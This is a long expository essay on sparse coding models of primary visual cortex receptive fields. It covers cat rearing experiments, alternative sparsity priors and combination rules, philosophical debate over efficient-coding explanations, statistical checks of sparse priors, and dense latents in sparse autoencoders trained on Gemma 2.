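Brito and Gerstner got edge filters from photographs with many nonlinearities, but they used sparse coding priors only in a model that adds its features together. Some other researchers trained several models on the distorted visual input of animals raised in unusual conditions, while others kept ordinary photographs and changed either the prior or the way features combine.

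### Cats with unusual visual experience

Experiments on cats show that changing the images an animal sees can change a cell's *receptive field*, the pattern of light and dark that drives the cell. Kittens raised with one eye covered, for example, end up with almost no cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to that eye. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) tests whether sparse coding models change in the same way.

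They cut 100,000 pairs of 25 × 25-pixel patches from 18 stereo photographs, one patch per eye, and altered them to imitate six kinds of abnormal rearing. They then trained ICA, a product of experts and k-means clustering on each version. A product of experts multiplies many heavy-tailed distributions, one per filter, and can be overcomplete. K-means clustering sorts patches into groups and uses each group's average as a feature.

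The table compares the cats with the product-of-experts model. After normal input, 17% of the model's units were monocular, meaning they responded almost entirely to one eye.

| Visual experience | Cells in cats | Units in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes of one orientation | More cells prefer that orientation | Same change |
| Horizontal stripes in one eye, vertical in the other | 53% monocular in one study | 31% monocular |
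| One eye covered | 1 of 84 cells responded to the covered eye in one study | None preferred the covered eye |
| Eyes covered in turn | 55% to 91% monocular | 89% monocular |
| One eye covered most of the time | Normal acuity in both eyes with about 30% binocular experience | Equal representation of both eyes with 40% |
| Misaligned eyes | About 80% monocular, none strongly binocular | 2% strongly binocular |

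ICA and k-means gave qualitatively similar results, except that ICA recovered far fewer features for an eye that was covered most of the time. Hunt and colleagues point out that their ICA model had only half as many features as the others and may have used them for the most common input. This exception may therefore come from the size of the dictionary rather than the prior.

The model agrees well with the cat data, but only approximately. The effect of the crossed stripes was weaker in the model than in the animals, and laboratories disagree so much about some conditions that a wide range of model results would count as a match. The agreement is worse for finer measurements. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, the offset between the two eyes' views in binocular ICA features is always a whole or half multiple of the feature's wavelength,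 a restriction that researchers have not found in mammals.

The models also learn everything from images, but some receptive field structure exists before a kitten opens its eyes. Hunt and colleagues had to leave 10% of the patches unaltered to keep the oriented features from collapsing in the two stripe conditions. They suggest that this 10% may stand in for what the cortex has established before birth or in the first days after it. They claim that sparse coding can account for the outcome of development, but not necessarily for its course.

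Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011) made a broader comparison in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, training five algorithms on images, sounds and touch. The algorithms were ICA, sparse coding, k-means, an early kind of sparse autoencoder, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns a probability distribution over its inputs. For the touch data, volunteers wearing latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, and photographs of the gloves showed where they had touched the objects in 1,248 grasps.

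They also altered the input for each sense. They filtered images to imitate goggles that pass only one orientation, added a pulsed tone to the sounds, and joined two fingers of the gloves to imitate an operation other researchers had performed on monkeys. All five algorithms learned too many features for the goggles' orientation and the tone's frequency, and learned touch features that spanned the joined fingers. Cortical cells in the animals had changed in the same ways. The five algorithms gave qualitatively similar results in every setting.

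The five algorithms also failed in the same ways. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a single round spot, and all five algorithms learned too few of these "blobs". None of them reproduced the preference of auditory cortex cells for an intermediate rate of change over time.

These results show that the input has a large effect and that the choice among these algorithms has a small one. Hunt and colleagues go further and conclude that early sensory development reflects an "impetus towards sparsity". Their comparison can't establish this, because all three of their models favour sparse responses, and a model that doesn't might have matched the cats equally well. Saxe and colleagues made such a comparison for touch. Principal component analysis, which does not favour sparse responses, gave features that typically spread over several fingers, while the features of the five algorithms and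 of the cortical cells stayed on one.

### Limiting the number of active units

The missing blobs led some modellers to reconsider the prior. Ringach's recordings from macaques contained blobs, ordinary edge detectors, and fields with many parallel stripes, but Olshausen and Field's algorithm produced almost only edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, suspected the form of the sparsity penalty. The Cauchy penalty limits how strongly units respond. It leaves many of them slightly active, and Rehn and Sommer call this *soft sparseness*. They replaced it with the L0 penalty, applied to a whole population of competing units, and call this *hard sparseness*:

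½‖x − Wz‖² + θ × (number of non-zero activities)

This penalty creates a gap in the distribution of activities. If the dictionary directions have length 1, a unit with activity a can reduce the first term by at most a²/2. Using the unit also adds θ, so it lowers the total only if the activity exceeds √(2θ). Rehn and Sommer used θ = 0.31 for their main comparison, so activities should be either zero or larger than about 0.79. The histogram did show such a gap.

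Rehn and Sommer trained both versions on 16 × 16 patches of natural images, with three times as many units as input dimensions. Both learned localised edge detectors. Only the version with hard sparseness also learned blobs and fields with many stripes, and its range of shapes was much closer to the macaque data. They attribute the difference to the L0 penalty selecting so few units for each patch that each dictionary direction learns from a small, closely matched set of patches.

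The kurtosis of the patches' projections onto the learned filters barely changed, from 6.6 with soft sparseness to 5.4 with hard sparseness. The final activities, after the units had competed, had kurtoses of 197 and 287 respectively. The two dictionaries contained different shapes even though the projections onto their filters had similarly heavy tails. This suggests that the competition between units produced the extra shapes, which would explain why an experiment on single units would miss them.

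Blobs can also appear without hard sparseness. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) reports that dictionaries with four times as many units as pixels show the same variety of shapes under the ordinary L1 penalty, although nobody had compared these shapes quantitatively with recordings. The paper's own network has no explicit prior over activities. Each unit adjusts its threshold to reach a target firing rate, inhibitory connections strengthen between units that fire together, and a Hebbian rule changes the input weights. The network's 1,536 units also learned the full range of shapes. Since spikes come in whole numbers and the target rate was low, only a few units could respond to any patch, so the network had hard sparseness in practice.

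### Replacing the sum with a maximum

The models so far assume that an image is a sum of features, which is wrong wherever one object hides another. Where one branch crosses in front of another, the pixels show only the front one. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) approximates this with a *maximum model*, which uses only the feature with the largest absolute value at each pixel. If two active features contribute 3 and 2 to a pixel, the linear model gives it a value of 5 and the maximum model gives it 3.

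They compared three models on the same patches. The first was standard sparse coding, with a Laplace prior and a sum. The second kept the sum but used a binary prior, under which a feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent. The third used the binary prior but replaced the sum with the maximum. The last two differ only in how they combine features, and both estimate their sparsity and noise level from the images.

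All three models learned many Gabor functions. The share of blobs was lowest in standard sparse coding, higher with the binary prior and by far the highest with the maximum. In a typical comparison, the maximum model used four to five features per patch, while the binary model with a sum used seven to eight. When Bornschein and colleagues fixed the sparsity of these two models at the same level, the maximum model still had many more blobs. Changing the initial filtering of the images altered the shares in both models but did not remove the difference.

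Bornschein and colleagues also explain why this happens. The sum of two crossed Gabor functions is approximately a round spot, but too bright. Standard sparse coding can correct the brightness by lowering both activities, so a separate round feature is unnecessary. Binary activities can't be lowered this way, so a separate round feature becomes useful. Under the maximum rule, two crossed Gabor functions don't produce a round spot at all, so the dictionary must contain a round feature to represent one.

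A related model separates the effect of the prior from that of the combination rule. *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding* (Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues, 2015) combines the maximum rule with a *spike-and-slab prior*. Under this prior, each activity is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise follows a Gaussian (the slab), so a feature can be absent or appear at varying strengths. The paper tests the model on artificial images of overlapping strokes, where the true components are known, and compares it with linear L1 sparse coding.

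The maximum model learned features that looked like single strokes, and the number of features it used for a patch rose almost in line with the true number of strokes. The linear model did not learn strokes at any of three penalty strengths. With the weakest penalty, it reconstructed the patches almost perfectly by using nearly 80 of its 100 features at once.

Shelton and colleagues then narrowed the slab, which makes the prior almost binary. This change had little effect on the learned features but made the reconstructions much worse. On photographs of undergrowth, the mean squared error rose from 76 to 290. The comparison with the linear model is less well controlled, because that model also had a different prior and training algorithm and, unlike the maximum model, could correct errors by subtracting features. A linear model with the spike-and-slab prior would have been a better control.

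Whether the prior matters therefore depends on the property being compared. All of these models of natural images learned localised, oriented filters. The proportion of blobs, the variety of other shapes and the number of active units changed with the prior, but the combination rule, which is not a prior over activities, had the largest effect on the proportion of blobs.

We still can't tell from blobs in the cortex which assumption is right, because hard sparseness, a large dictionary and a maximum rule can all produce them. The shares of blobs recorded in macaques, ferrets and mice tended to be lower than in the maximum model and much higher than in the two linear models, so none of the three fits exactly. Bornschein and colleagues propose a more direct test that records how cells respond to two crossing lines and to each line alone. The linear model predicts a larger difference between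 these responses than the maximum model does.

### Why a feature is useful and how it arose

Suppose that a sparse coding model reproduced the cortex perfectly. Would it then explain why the cells respond as they do?

One answer relies on *Vision* (1982), in which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. In sparse coding, the goal of describing images accurately with few active units belongs to the computational level. The inference procedure and the Hebbian update are algorithmic, and synapses are part of the implementation.

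On this view, Olshausen and Field's model is supposed to explain why edge filters are useful, given the images that animals see. It could do this without describing how the filters arose, just as aerodynamics can explain a wing's shape without describing how the wing grew. So it is no objection that real neurons don't minimise a penalty by the method in their paper.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defends explanations of this kind in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) against philosophers who hold that a model in neuroscience explains something only if its parts correspond to parts of a mechanism. She argues that the same computation often has many biophysical realisations, so the details of any one contribute little to explaining why the computation is there. Neuroscientists instead explain it by its benefits for coding information. She calls this *efficient coding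 explanation* and compares it with optimality explanations elsewhere in biology.

Chirimuuta sets the biophysics aside because the details of a mechanism explain little when many mechanisms would give the same result. The results of Saxe and colleagues fit this well, since five quite different algorithms gave the same features. But by the same reasoning, the exact shape of a prior explains little if many priors would give the same features. An efficient coding explanation of edge filters is therefore consistent with Brito and Gerstner's findings only if it refers to a broad preference for heavy tails rather than to a specific distribution such as the Laplace or Cauchy.

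A feature may be useful for a sparse code but have arisen for another reason. To show that it was learned because it was useful, we need evidence that the process that produced it was sensitive to its usefulness. Saxe and colleagues chose the settings of their algorithms to fit the biological data, and they note that they therefore can't assess whether the resulting codes are efficient. They add that a learning algorithm could describe how receptive fields develop and still produce an inefficient code.

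### Objections from the debate over Bayesian models

Psychologists had a similar argument about Bayesian models of cognition, which explain behaviour as the best possible inference from a prior and data. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) criticised attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles without reference to psychological or neural processes. They compared these attempts with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside.

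Bowers and Davis (2012) argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that modellers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the assumed costs and benefits in so many ways that the models become impossible to refute. They used "just so story" to mean a mathematical analysis that can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They also argued that many of the important constraints on the mind come from biology, evolution and the way it processes information, rather than from what would be optimal for the task.

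The work on receptive fields gives this objection some support. When Ringach's recordings showed blobs that sparse coding had not predicted, modellers kept the idea of an efficient code and changed the penalty, the number of units or the combination rule. Each change improved the fit. Rehn and Sommer chose the value of θ that best matched the biological shapes, and Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and reported the best ones. As safeguards, Rehn and Sommer tuned the soft version in the same way, and Saxe and colleagues checked that settings chosen for one sense still gave qualitatively similar results for the other two. Even so, a close fit after such a search is weaker evidence than a close fit without one.

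Conversely, several different goals can lead to the same feature. Rehn and Sommer mention that receptive fields like those of simple cells also arise from codes that stay the same when an object moves or changes size, and from codes that change slowly over time. *Competition improves robustness against loss of information* concludes that similarity to recorded receptive fields is an important test of a model, but that choosing between models requires further criteria, such as whether a model still works when some information is missing.

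Bayesian modellers rejected much of the criticism. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that nobody holds the position Jones and Love attacked, and that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and neural circuits and do compare competing models. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) objected that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use these models and had not tested the Bayesian framework against specific alternatives. They also held that we may give an optimal solution a *teleological explanation*, which explains it by its purpose.

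Bowers and Davis answered that, in practice, researchers treat a successful model as evidence both for the purpose and for the claim that people are close to optimal. The same can happen with sparse coding. Hunt and colleagues, for example, describe their results as evidence of a causal link between receptive fields and optimal representations of visual input. The rearing experiments show a causal link between visual input and receptive fields, but a match between cats and models doesn't test whether the resulting fields are optimal.

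The Bayesian reply is strongest when researchers compare models. Bornschein and colleagues changed one assumption, let each model estimate its own sparsity, and identified a measurement for which the two models predict different results. A model that such a measurement could refute is not a just-so story, even if it is wrong.

### Is the world itself sparse enough to explain the features?

A defender of sparse coding can accept that no particular prior explains the features and argue that the structure of the images does. Daniel Graham, a psychologist who studies visual coding, takes this position in his essay *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*. He argues that the structure that matters in natural environments is itself sparse, so any system that learns to represent those environments efficiently will become sparse, even if its training doesn't reward sparseness. He points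 to early convolutional networks, which learned to classify images from labelled examples. Their first-layer filters often resembled Gabor functions, although the networks weren't trained to produce sparse activity.

This is a better argument than the one from the fit of a prior, and we can test it. If heavy tails in the input determine the features, then changing the tails should change the features, even when the input's variance stays the same.

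Hunt and colleagues ran this test on their models by mixing natural patches with noise in which every pixel had an independent, heavy-tailed value. For comparison, they used Gaussian and uniform noise with the same mean and variance. When half of the training patches were heavy-tailed noise, the product of experts learned tiny, sharply localised features. Some of this localisation was still visible when 90% of the patches were natural. Gaussian and uniform noise had much weaker effects. K-means deviated somewhat from this pattern, but heavy-tailed noise also changed its features strongly. Hunt and colleagues proposed raising animals with heavy-tailed noise to find out whether the cortex responds the same way.

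The simulations favour Graham's view that input statistics account for much of what is learned, but they don't show that the input is sufficient. Brito and Gerstner's rules learned random patterns from the same photographs when their sign was reversed, and with elliptical data even a rule with the right sign doesn't single out any direction.

Graham's claim about "any" efficient learner also needs an independent measure of efficiency, because otherwise we could dismiss every system without sparse activity as inefficient. He accepts that people can build intelligent machines that are not particularly sparse, and says that modern transformers, the networks behind current language models, were not designed to be sparse. He expects sparse designs to prevail in the long run because they use less energy. This forecast is based on energy use and doesn't show that sparse structure in the world forces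 every successful learner to become sparse.

Graham's example of the convolutional networks is another problem for the original inference. If a network learned edge filters when trained only to produce correct labels, then a sparse prior can't be the reason it learned them. He calls sparseness a "signature" of learning, which is a weaker claim than calling it a cause. Sparse activity may be a sign that a system has found structure in its input, whatever objective it was trained on.

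The defence therefore works by dropping the claim that the assumed prior explains the features. Edge filters are learned because photographs have heavy-tailed structure and a broad class of learning rules responds to it.

This explanation accounts for why the filters are edges and not random patterns, and why a cat with misaligned eyes has few binocular cells. It can't account for the proportion of blobs, because that proportion changes between rules that all favour heavy tails. Explaining the proportion requires the more specific assumptions about how many units may be active, how large the dictionary is and how features combine.

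## Does sparse activity confirm the sparse prior?

Edge filters give heavy-tailed responses to photographs, and a sparse prior assumes heavy-tailed activity. How strongly this agreement supports the prior depends on how often a wrong model would show it too, so we first need to know what a correct model predicts about its own activities.

### What a correct model predicts

For each item x, Bayes' rule gives a *posterior* distribution p(z | x), which spreads probability over all the activities that could have produced the item. Suppose that we average these posteriors over the whole data set. If the data really come from the model, the items follow the model's own distribution p(x), and the average is

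∫ p(z | x) p(x) dx = ∫ p(x, z) dx = p(z)

which is the prior. Under a correct model, then, the posterior averaged over the data equals the prior.

Seth, Murray and Williams (2017) turn this identity into a test in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*. They draw one set of activities from each item's posterior, pool the draws from all items and compare the pool with the prior. The draws need to come from many items because repeated draws from one item's posterior would describe only that item.

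A correct model must meet this condition, so if the pooled posteriors differ from the prior by more than chance allows, some part of the model is wrong. The prior may still be right, because a wrong noise level, too few features or an unsuitable rule for combining them can also shift the posteriors.

The condition is not sufficient. If every entry of the dictionary is zero, the data carry no information about the activities, so the posterior for each item equals the prior. The average posterior then also equals the prior, whatever the data, and the model meets the condition exactly without having learned anything. Checking the reconstructions would reveal this failure, and Seth and colleagues suggest also testing whether each item is a plausible outcome of its sampled activities.

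A model can pass both tests and still leave its features undetermined. For example, ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources. With white Gaussian data and a unit-variance Gaussian prior, every rotation of the features gives perfect reconstructions and activities that follow the prior exactly.

### Why a histogram of best-fit activities is a different test

Researchers who use sparse coding often plot a histogram of the *best-fit* activities, the most probable set for each item. The histogram leaves out the uncertainty within each posterior, which matters even in the simplest model.

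Suppose a feature's activity has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and x is that activity plus Gaussian noise, also with variance 1. Given x, the posterior has variance ½, and its mean, x/2, is the best-fit activity. Across items, the best-fit activity has variance ½, which is half the prior variance. The variance within the posteriors accounts for the other half. Someone who expected a histogram of best-fit activities to match the prior would therefore reject this model even though it is correct.

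With an L1 penalty, inference also changes the shape of the histogram. Suppose the dictionary is orthonormal, so its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Inference then solves a separate threshold problem for each feature, as in the one-unit case, except that activities can now be negative.

The same method can be applied to white Gaussian noise, which contains no sparse structure. The projections are Gaussian with unit variance, so a threshold of 1 sets 68% of them to zero, namely those between −1 and 1. The kurtosis rises from 3 for the projections to about 11.9 for the activities, almost twice that of a Laplace distribution. Every orthonormal dictionary gives the same result.

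Raising the threshold makes the activities as sparse as we like. At a threshold of 3, 0.27% of them are nonzero, which is close to the share of latents that Li and colleagues found active in their sparse autoencoder for Gemma. That autoencoder did not learn from noise, but we could not infer this from the share of active latents alone.

The histogram is just as unhelpful when the sparse model is true. Suppose the activities follow a Laplace distribution with density ½e^(−|z|), the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the L1 penalty corresponds to this prior. The threshold is again 1, and the best-fit activity is exactly zero on 48% of items. The Laplace prior is continuous, so it gives exact zeros no probability. The histogram therefore has a spike at zero that the prior lacks, even though the prior is correct. If we replace the data with Gaussian data of the same total variance, the share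 of zeros is 44%. A researcher who saw only these two shares would have little reason to think that just one of the data sets came from a sparse source.

Comparing a learned dictionary with an untrained one, as Olshausen and Field did, is more informative than a single histogram because inference affects both codes.

### A perfect match without a feature

We could avoid the distortion with a model that has no noise and as many features as inputs, as in basic ICA. The posterior for each item is then a single point, so the histogram of a feature's activity is its averaged posterior. Even then, we may learn nothing about the feature from a match between this histogram and the prior.

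Elliptical data, such as white Gaussian noise with a random contrast, give an exact example. Let each item be

x = √v · g

where g is a white Gaussian vector and v is a single random number that multiplies its variance. Let v follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that low contrast is common and high contrast is rare.

Choose any direction w of length 1. The projection of g onto w is Gaussian with unit variance, so for a given v, the projection of x is Gaussian with variance v. Averaging over v gives the density of a projection u:

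∫ e^(−v) · (2πv)^(−½) · e^(−u²/2v) dv = (1/√2) · e^(−√2·|u|)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The right side is exactly a Laplace distribution with unit variance.

This holds for every w, so even a direction chosen at random matches a Laplace prior perfectly. ICA would find a complete set of directions whose activities all had the predicted distribution, even though nothing in the data favors these directions over others.

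The full check on the model would still fail, because the prior is a joint distribution in which the activities are independent. Here they share v, so when one activity is large, the others tend to be large too. For two perpendicular directions, the average product of the squared activities is 2, but it would be 1 if the activities were independent. The correlation between the squares is 0.2. Histograms of single features cannot show this dependence.

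Mixing the activities can reveal whether they are dependent, because mixing brings independent variables closer to a Gaussian. An equal mixture of 48 independent Laplace activities would have a kurtosis of 3.06, but in the example every mixture has a kurtosis of 6 because it is another projection.

### Heavy tails from contrast in natural images

Photographs are much like this example. A patch of clear sky has almost no contrast, while a patch of foliage has a lot. Filters of many shapes, as long as they ignore average brightness, respond weakly to most flat patches and can respond strongly to busy ones. Pooled across patches, the responses have a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. For such filters, the variation in local contrast alone predicts this distribution well, including its kurtosis.

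Choosing filters for high kurtosis can produce a poor one. On ordinary photographs, the difference between two neighbouring pixels can have heavier tails than the outputs of filters that resemble cortical receptive fields, even though its signal-to-noise ratio is worse.

Seth and colleagues found the effect of shared contrast when they applied their check to a 16-feature model of 50,000 image patches, each 8 × 8 pixels. With a Gaussian prior, the sampled activities were too concentrated around zero. The spread of one activity also depended on the size of another, which would not happen if the activities were independent. A Laplace prior failed in similar ways.

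They then tried a prior in which all the activities for a patch share one variance, which takes one of eight learned values. This is the contrast model from the example with eight levels of contrast. The pooled activities now followed the prior closely, and the prior also reproduced the dependence between activities. A statistical test could still detect a difference, as we might expect with 800,000 sampled values.

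The three priors led to dictionaries that spanned a similar space. But the prior that described the activities best stays the same when the activities are rotated, so it cannot determine which individual directions within that space are features.

### How much do the learned directions add?

If contrast gives every direction heavy tails, we should compare learned directions with random ones. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, made this comparison on about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels from photographs of natural scenes around Bristol. They whitened the patches in several ways, which produce very different filters. One version followed the whitening with a random rotation, and another used ICA to find the best rotation, which gave the familiar localised, oriented filters.

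They described the shape of each response distribution by an exponent p in a density proportional to exp(−|u/s|^p), where s sets the width. An exponent of 2 gives a Gaussian, an exponent of 1 gives a Laplace distribution, and lower values give heavier tails. The average exponent for random directions was 1.01 in grey images and 1.04 in colour images, compared with 0.84 and 0.77 for ICA.

A Laplace prior therefore describes the random directions almost perfectly and the learned ones less well. If we judged features by how well they match the prior, we would have to prefer the random directions.

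ICA is meant to make filter responses independent, so Eichhorn and colleagues also measured how much each set of filters reduced the *multi-information*. This is the sum of the entropies of the individual responses minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only when the responses are independent. In grey images, random whitening reduced it by 3.13 bits per dimension compared with the original pixels, and ICA reduced it by a further 0.08 bits. ICA's further reduction was 2.4% of the total reduction in grey images and 3.2% in colour images.

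These small numbers agree with earlier work on other patch sizes. In *Factorial coding of natural images*, Bethge (2006) compared ICA with several transforms that remove only pairwise correlations, using patches from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels. The transforms differed by 5% or less, and ICA's gain over the others was always below 2%.

Eichhorn and colleagues then fitted a model with no preferred directions, in which the whitened patches have a spherical distribution, like the example with random contrast. It has only two parameters, which describe the distribution of the patches' lengths, while the ICA model for colour patches has more than 10,000. The table gives each model's improvement over random whitening with independent responses, measured as the reduction in code length for new patches.

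| Model | Grey images, bits per dimension | Colour images, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components, whitened | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Whitening that stays closest to the original pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| ICA | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Spherical model | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The spherical model gained more than three times as much as ICA on grey images. Knowing a patch's overall contrast helps more in predicting its pixels than knowing the best set of independent edge filters.

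A shuffling test confirmed that the ICA activities are not independent. Eichhorn and colleagues randomly shuffled each ICA feature's activities across patches, using a separate shuffle for each feature. This leaves every histogram unchanged but destroys any dependence between features. They then converted the shuffled activities into responses along random directions. The shuffling changed the distribution of these responses from nearly Laplace to nearly Gaussian. It would have made no difference if the original activities had been independent.

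Some earlier studies had reported larger gains from edge filters. Lewicki and Olshausen found that their learned dictionaries improved on traditional ones by 15–20%. Eichhorn and colleagues object that the images in that comparison had already been filtered to remove many of the pairwise correlations, so the percentage is of a smaller total. They could not explain why another group had found an advantage of more than 100% on the same colour images they used.

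They also accept that a small share of the statistical dependence could matter for vision, since textures can differ in exactly this kind of structure. They partly answer this concern by noting that patches generated by the ICA model do not look noticeably more natural than patches generated with random directions. Their results concern linear filters with independent responses, so a nonlinear model might make better use of orientation.

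The small gain is compatible with Brito and Gerstner's finding that many learning rules lead to edge filters, because a learning rule follows differences in score between directions, even when they are small compared with the score that all directions share. But most of the heavy-tailed shape in a histogram is not specific to edges. To separate out the part that is, we have to compare the learned filters with other filters on the same images.

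### Comparing priors by how well they predict

Researchers can compare several priors by how well the resulting models predict held-out data. *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) does this for 12 × 12 patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs. It compares standard L1 optimisation, a Bayesian model with a Laplace prior, and a Bayesian model with a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient a nonzero probability of being exactly zero.

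The three methods performed about equally when the dictionary was small. In overcomplete dictionaries, with up to 192 features for 144 pixels, the Bayesian methods did better. The spike-and-slab model did much better than the other two, especially at filling in missing pixels.

L1 optimisation and the Bayesian Laplace model assume the same prior, so the difference between them must come from how they treat uncertainty about the activities. A poor result for L1 therefore does not by itself show that the Laplace prior is a poor choice.

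Other comparisons also favour priors sparser than the Laplace. *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (Berkes, Turner and Sahani, 2007) used Student-t priors, whose tails range from nearly Gaussian to extremely heavy. It compared these priors and different dictionary sizes using Bayesian model selection, which in effect penalises flexibility that the data do not require. For natural images, this method favoured extremely sparse priors but dictionaries with only modestly more elements than the input had dimensions.

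In *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler*, Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge learned the shape of the prior as well as the dictionary. The learned distributions resembled a spike and slab. This answers a complaint about circularity, because the training procedure could have learned a less sparse shape but did not.

Another way to improve on the Laplace prior is to let its width vary. *Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* (2010) describes the coefficients of image patches with a mixture of exponentials, which averages Laplace distributions of many widths. A single mixture shared by the whole dictionary fitted much better than a separate Laplace distribution for each feature. The best width also varied between regions of an image. This suggests that the Laplace prior fails mainly because the scale of the activities changes from place to place,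 as it would if contrast varied, rather than because some features are typically stronger than others.

These comparisons are better evidence than a resemblance between a histogram and a prior, because they can show that an unsuitable prior is worse than the alternatives. They support the general assumption that activities in such models are very sparse, and they count against the Laplace prior.

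Likelihood comparisons evaluate a whole model, however, so a new prior can raise the likelihood by describing the same activities more accurately, with hardly any change to the dictionary. They also cover only the models that the researchers included. In Eichhorn and colleagues' study, models with edge filters did best among those with independent activities, but the spherical model, which has no features to interpret, did better than all of them.

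### Activity can become less sparse during learning

A change over time may be better evidence than a final histogram. If a system is learning a sparse code, we might expect its activity to become sparser as its features improve. Pietro Berkes and colleagues tested this in awake young ferrets watching natural films. As the ferrets matured, the activity the films evoked in their visual cortex became less sparse, and the researchers argued that this contradicts sparse coding.

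In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) showed that the conclusion does not follow. They used the spiking network that Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese introduced in 2011. The network's target firing rate largely determines how sparse its final activity is, and its starting values determine whether it approaches that level from above or below.

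A network of 250 units was trained twice on the same photographs, with the same learning rates and target. In one run, the units started with high thresholds and strong inhibition between them, so few fired at first, and activity became less sparse during training. In the other run, thresholds and inhibition started low, and activity became sparser. Both runs began with random filters, ended with localised, oriented ones, and reached very similar final levels of sparseness.

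Zylberberg and DeWeese checked that the filters from the two runs were equally good by comparing them with 250 receptive fields from macaques. For each receptive field, a program shifted, rotated and resized every filter of the model to find the best match. The quality of the matches showed no statistically significant difference between the two runs. Both sets of filters matched the macaque receptive fields slightly less well than those receptive fields matched one another.

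They used three measures of sparseness: the share of inactive units, how unevenly a response is spread over the units, and how unevenly one unit's responses are spread over images. To imitate the ferret recordings, which mixed the signals of several cells, they summed the activity of units in groups of eight. All three measures fell in the first run and rose in the second.

The same thing happened when Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only the size of the random starting weights in Olshausen and Field's original program. When the dictionary directions are short, a unit needs a large activity to contribute much to the reconstruction, and large activities incur a large penalty. Inference therefore switches off units that would help only a little. When the directions are long, smaller activities are enough and incur a smaller penalty, so more units take part. A program that starts with short directions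 therefore has very sparse activity at first, and the activity becomes less sparse as the directions grow to their final length.

The ferret recordings therefore don't refute sparse coding. A rise in sparseness during training is likewise only weak support for it, since the starting weights can determine whether sparseness rises or falls. In the first run, the network learned edge filters while its activity became less sparse, so we should not describe the learning as a steady search for sparser activity. Zylberberg and DeWeese also stress that "sparse" can be a comparison or an absolute description, so activity can become less sparse and still be sparse.

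### Dense latents in sparse autoencoders

The averaged-posterior check does not apply directly to a sparse autoencoder, because the encoder gives one value for each latent rather than a posterior distribution. We can still compare the activities informally with the assumptions behind the training objective.

A penalty with the same weight for every latent corresponds to the same prior for every latent, but real latents differ widely in how often they are active. On layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, for example, one latent promotes words that begin with "br" and is active on 0.6% of *tokens*, the words or word pieces that the model processes. Another promotes words that begin with "r" and is active on 16%.

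These figures come from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which defines *dense latents* as those active on more than 10% of tokens. The paper's counts imply that layer 25 has roughly a hundred of them. They are a tiny part of a dictionary with thousands of latents, but together they must account for more than ten active latents on an average token.

Dense latents fit a sparse prior badly and are often hard to interpret from examples of the text that activates them. Some researchers suspected that they were by-products of training. To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 25 and found the *subspace* that its dense latents span, meaning all the directions that weighted sums of those latents can produce. They removed this subspace from the language model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they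 trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned new ones. It learned almost none, while the control still learned many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

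The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something specific in the language model's activations, but not that each dense latent is a true component. The control used the same number of latents, but the two removals may have taken away different amounts of variance. Removing a subspace also removes every direction in it, so the result would be the same if the SAE had found the right subspace but the wrong directions within it. For example, many dense latents form pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent that cannot be negative can represent only half of a line.

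Sun and colleagues compared the activity of dense latents with properties of the text and of the model's output to find out what the latents represent. Some track a token's position in its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Every token has a position, and a model needs this information constantly, for example to predict when a sentence will end, so a prior under which it is usually absent is wrong for it.

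Other dense latents distinguish content words, such as nouns and verbs, from words such as "the" and "in". About a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25 (21 of them) promote or suppress words with a particular first letter.

The best evidence for a function comes from interventions. About 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 lie partly in directions that have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along one pair of these directions, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held fixed the step that rescales the model's activations. This suggests that the model uses the pair to regulate its confidence through that step. Other latents in the group had hardly any effect, so belonging to the group does not show that a latent has a function.

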